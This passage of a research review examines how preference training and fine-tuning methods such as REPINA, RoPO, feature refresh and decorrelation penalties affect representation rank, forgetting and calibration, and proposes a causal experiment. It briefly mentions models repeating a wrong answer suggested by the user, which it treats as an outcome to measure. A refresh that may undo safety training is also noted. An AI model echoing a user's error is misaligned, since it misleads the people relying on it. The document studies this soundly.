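where φ is a small network that tries to reconstruct the old state from the new one. Suppose hidden states have two independent entries, each with a variance of one. If fine-tuning adds 5 to the first entry, φ can subtract it again and the penalty is zero. If fine-tuning sets the second entry to zero, φ can't recover it, and the penalty averages one per example.

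On the six datasets outside the standard GLUE collection, REPINA beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 4.5 points. But about 85 per cent of that gain came from one dataset, on which ordinary fine-tuning did unusually badly. On the other five, the average gain was 0.8 points.

The researchers also tried a version without φ that keeps the hidden states close to their old values. The version with φ did better on nine of the 13 datasets, so keeping information may matter more than staying close to the old values. However, the two versions acted on different layers, and most of the differences were half a point or less. Penalising changes in the weights, without constraining the representations, also beat ordinary fine-tuning on 11 datasets.

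### Rotating the weights during DPO

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, applied a geometric constraint to preference training. They blame DPO's forgetting and repetitive replies on neurons that come to point in similar directions, where a neuron is one vector of weights. They measure this crowding with hyperspherical energy,

Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖,

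summed over all pairs of neurons after rescaling each to length one. A pair 90 degrees apart contributes 0.71, and a pair 10 degrees apart contributes 5.7. In the attention weights they examined in the first two layers, SFT lowered this energy and DPO raised it. It rose more when a smaller β let the model move further from the reference model, so crowding and distance increased together.

Their method, RoPO, keeps the DPO loss but restricts how the weights can change:

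W′ = m · R(W/‖W‖).

The matrix W/‖W‖ contains the original neurons, scaled to length one, R is a trainable rotation that they all share, and m contains their trainable lengths. Training can rotate the neurons together and change their lengths, but the angle between any two stays the same, so the energy can't rise. RoPO applies this to the query and value weights in the attention layers, and trains only 0.015 per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

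Fixed angles between neurons do not guarantee that the hidden states keep their dimensions. In the earlier example, turning a matrix kept the angles between its neurons the same but reduced the effective rank of its outputs from 2 to 1.07. Yang and colleagues did not report the effective rank of hidden states.

To test forgetting, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on eight question sets, mostly about common sense, then trained it on conversations and preferences and tested it on the questions again. The table shows the average accuracy on the questions and the length-adjusted share of replies that a judge preferred to GPT-4's.

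| Training | Preferred to GPT-4 (%) | Accuracy on old questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.4 | 85.0 |
| DPO | 11.6 | 83.8 |
| SimPO | 12.7 | 70.5 |
| IPO, which aims for a fixed preference margin | 7.6 | 85.1 |
| DPO with a low-rank adapter | 9.4 | 85.0 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 |

RoPO gave the best result in both columns. But DPO had lost only 1.2 points, and both IPO and the low-rank adapter prevented that loss without holding any angles fixed, so RoPO's constraint is not necessary to prevent forgetting. RoPO may still offer a better trade-off, because IPO and the low-rank adapter learned less of the preferred behaviour.

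SimPO's large drop probably isn't all due to lost knowledge, because the SimPO-trained model scored 33.6 per cent on a set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50. Yang and colleagues noticed that preference-trained models sometimes ignored the answer format or replied "Sorry, I don't know."

A second experiment comes closer to a matched comparison, because DPO and RoPO both scored 77.3 per cent on new mathematics problems after training on mathematics. On a science test outside the training domain, the score fell from 58.9 to 57.2 per cent with DPO, but only to 58.7 with RoPO. IPO also scored 58.7 on the science test, but its mathematics score was slightly lower.

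RoPO also limited how far the model's probabilities moved. They changed in much the same way as under DPO with a β of 0.3, three times the usual strength. Yang and colleagues tested DPO at this setting on instruction following but not on either knowledge test, so we can't tell whether RoPO protected knowledge by preserving angles or by keeping the model close to the reference model. RoPO's replies were also more varied than those from most other methods. None of the benchmarks measured calibration or honesty.

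The size of RoPO's advantage in instruction following is also uncertain. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, Yang and colleagues report a lead over the best alternative of 1.9 to 4.0 points in the preprint and 6.2 to 7.5 points in the conference abstract.

### Replay, refresh and decorrelation

Liu and colleagues tested four remedies for the fall in effective rank that they measured over successive stages of training.

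- *Mixed replay* replaces 5, 10 or 20 per cent of each stage's data with general or earlier examples. More varied data should produce updates in more directions. The vision remedies changed the loss or the network instead, so the nearest parallel is making images more different from one another relative to the alterations.
- *Feature refresh* adds a short stage of general instructions after a stage that has narrowed the representations. It works like replay, but afterwards.
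- *A cosine penalty* adds the average squared cosine between pairs of centred hidden states to the loss. This resembles the repulsion between images in contrastive learning.
- *Decorrelated updates* penalise a new adapter for changing the model along directions that earlier adapters used. If two updates each use 16 directions and share exactly four, the penalty is four times its weight in the loss. Barlow Twins applies a similar idea to the entries of an embedding.

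The cosine penalty is the most direct intervention on dimensionality. Suppose we rescale m centred hidden states to length one, and the average squared cosine between pairs is L. The eigenvalues of their uncentred second-moment matrix, before division by m, add up to m, and the squares of those eigenvalues add up to m + m(m−1)L. Their participation ratio is therefore

m / (1 + (m−1)L).

With 1,000 states, lowering L from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the ratio from 91 to 167. The penalty does not depend on the lengths of the states, so Liu and colleagues suggest also enforcing a minimum variance, as in VICReg, if those lengths become distorted.

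They give exact results only for the refresh. The future-task score below measures how well the model does on a new task after a short, fixed amount of training on it. Similarity to the base model is 1 when the two models' hidden states have the same geometry.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Effective rank (share) | Future-task score | Similarity to base | Logit entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.63 | 64.9 | 0.80 | 3.74 |
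| After safety training | 0.58 | 60.7 | 0.72 | 3.21 |
| After the refresh | 0.64 | 65.2 | 0.78 | 3.67 |

The refresh restored effective rank and the ability to learn a new task. It also brought the model closer to the base model and made its outputs less concentrated. The refreshed model resembles the model before safety training on every measure, so the refresh may have just undone the safety training. The tables don't give the refreshed model's refusal rate, which would help check this.

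These numbers also can't show which change matters. Across the six checkpoints for this model, the future-task score has a correlation of at least 0.97 with effective rank, with similarity to the base model and with logit entropy. The same data therefore also fit the explanation that distance from the base model or output collapse makes later learning harder.

Liu and colleagues report results for the other three remedies only in charts, which show collapse, performance on the target task and performance on future tasks. They call a remedy successful only if it keeps most of the intended behaviour. They did not report whether any of the four remedies improved calibration or honesty, and a model that learns new tasks quickly may still have forgotten old facts.

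### When more dimensions come with more damage

Raising effective rank does not by itself protect a model. Kakati's image encoders got worse as their rank rose, and the same can happen to a language model. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, trained Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps on the same eight instruction examples. The resulting model's loss on new text was 75 per cent higher than that of a normally trained model, yet its effective rank was 329, compared with 175 for the normally trained one.

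During the training, the largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820. The other directions together therefore gained variance, so the shrinking top direction does not by itself explain this result.

Decorrelation has also produced gains that are hard to attribute to the number of dimensions the model uses. In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025) ran several parallel streams through one small Qwen model, each with its own adapter, and combined their hidden states. A Barlow Twins penalty removed correlations between different features in different streams. With the best number of streams chosen for each task, scores on six hallucination benchmarks were on average 14.6 per cent higher than with a single stream. A single stream did best on three tests of factual recall.

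Some of those gains started from a very low base. In HaluEval, a model normally judges whether a text contains a hallucination, so guessing scores about 0.5. The best scores on its three parts were 0.45, 0.50 and 0.52. TruthfulQA scores also improved, but that benchmark measures truthfulness, not honesty.

To test whether similarity between streams lowers scores, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar swapped some hidden states between them. This made the streams more alike and lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points, but swapping also corrupts the computation in other ways, which could explain the drop. When they applied the adapters and the penalty only to the attention modules, the streams were less decorrelated, yet the gain was larger (12.8 per cent instead of 4.9). The experiment used continued pretraining, so it doesn't show whether decorrelation would help during preference training.

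*DRIVE* (2026), a method for weighting training data, includes a diversity term based on the determinant of a covariance matrix. Of the four settings tested on Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest gave the highest mathematics score, 64.5 per cent, but the lowest MMLU score, 55.7. All four settings included the term, so the comparison doesn't show whether diversity protected any knowledge.

| Method | What it controls | What else changes | What researchers tested |
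|---|---|---|---|
| R3F and R4F | Sensitivity to noise | Probably distance from the starting model | Task performance, probes |
| REPINA | Whether old states can be reconstructed | Distance from the pretrained states | Task performance, probes |
| RoPO | Angles between neurons | Distance from the reference model, number of trained parameters, variety of replies | Instruction following, old questions |
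| Refresh | Training data | Amount of training, distance from the base, output entropy | Learning a new task |
| Parallel streams | Correlation between streams | Architecture, averaging of hidden states | Hallucination tests, factual recall |

No study published up to December 2026 seems to have added a variance or decorrelation penalty to preference training and then measured both knowledge and either calibration or honesty.

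### An experiment that could isolate the cause

The *ECHO* experiments, in which preference training made models repeat a single token, show how to test a geometric cause. Li and colleagues added the suspected cause, a shared offset, to the base model. They also trained models with the offset excluded from part of the loss. In Llama-2, the offset then kept most of its length but no longer favoured one token, and the collapse did not occur. Rewarding the model instead for keeping the preferred reply probable did not prevent the collapse.

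Researchers could test the effect of lost dimensions in a similar way without any new training.

1. Run the same texts through a model before and after preference training, and find the directions in which variance has fallen.
2. Shrink those directions in the original model by the same amount. If the variance along one has fallen from 1 to 0.25, halve each hidden state's deviation from the mean along it.
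3. Enlarge the same directions in the trained model to restore their original variance.
4. Repeat both changes along random directions that start with similar variance.

The narrowing probably caused the loss of knowledge if shrinking makes the original model lose the same facts, enlarging restores them in the trained model, and the random changes do neither. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because later layers may have adapted to the smaller signal, and enlarging a direction also enlarges any noise in it.

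A stronger test would train several branches from one checkpoint on the same preference pairs and refusals.

| Branch | Addition to the DPO loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Shows the usual effect |
| Wide | A penalty when variance along an original direction falls below its starting value | Preserves dimensions |
| Narrow | A penalty on variance in the weaker directions | Removes dimensions |
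| Control | An equally strong penalty on movement of the mean hidden state | Changes the geometry without targeting rank |

The floor in the wide branch is set relative to the original model, so adding useless variance in other directions can't satisfy it. But noise along the original directions could satisfy it, so the researchers would also need fresh probes to check that the information is still there.

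Researchers would train each branch with several values of β, save many checkpoints and compare only those with the same refusal rate, accuracy on new preference pairs and KL divergence from the starting model. For example, three checkpoints might all refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests and have the same KL divergence, but have effective ranks of 600, 800 and 1,000. The prompts used to measure KL divergence should not involve the facts in the knowledge test, because forgetting those facts would itself increase the divergence.

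The study should report calibration both with and without matching the checkpoints on output entropy. If lost dimensions make outputs sharper and this causes overconfidence, matching on entropy would hide a real effect.

Wang's experiments also show why the researchers should set their matching rules on some training runs and test them on others. Warning thresholds based on any two of the three healthy runs produced a false alarm on the third. The number of runs also matters, because the lowest p-value a one-sided permutation test can give is 1/20 with three runs in each of two branches and 1/252 with five.

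The outcomes to measure are recall of rare facts that the starting model knew, AUROC, and expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling. Another is how often a model repeats a wrong answer suggested by the user even though a newly trained probe can still recover the right one.

If the wide branch retains more facts and separates its right and wrong answers better than the narrow branch when both have the same behaviour and are equally far from the original model, the loss of dimensions is causing harm. If the branches do equally well at each distance, and both do worse as the distance grows, methods such as RoPO probably help by keeping the model close to the original.
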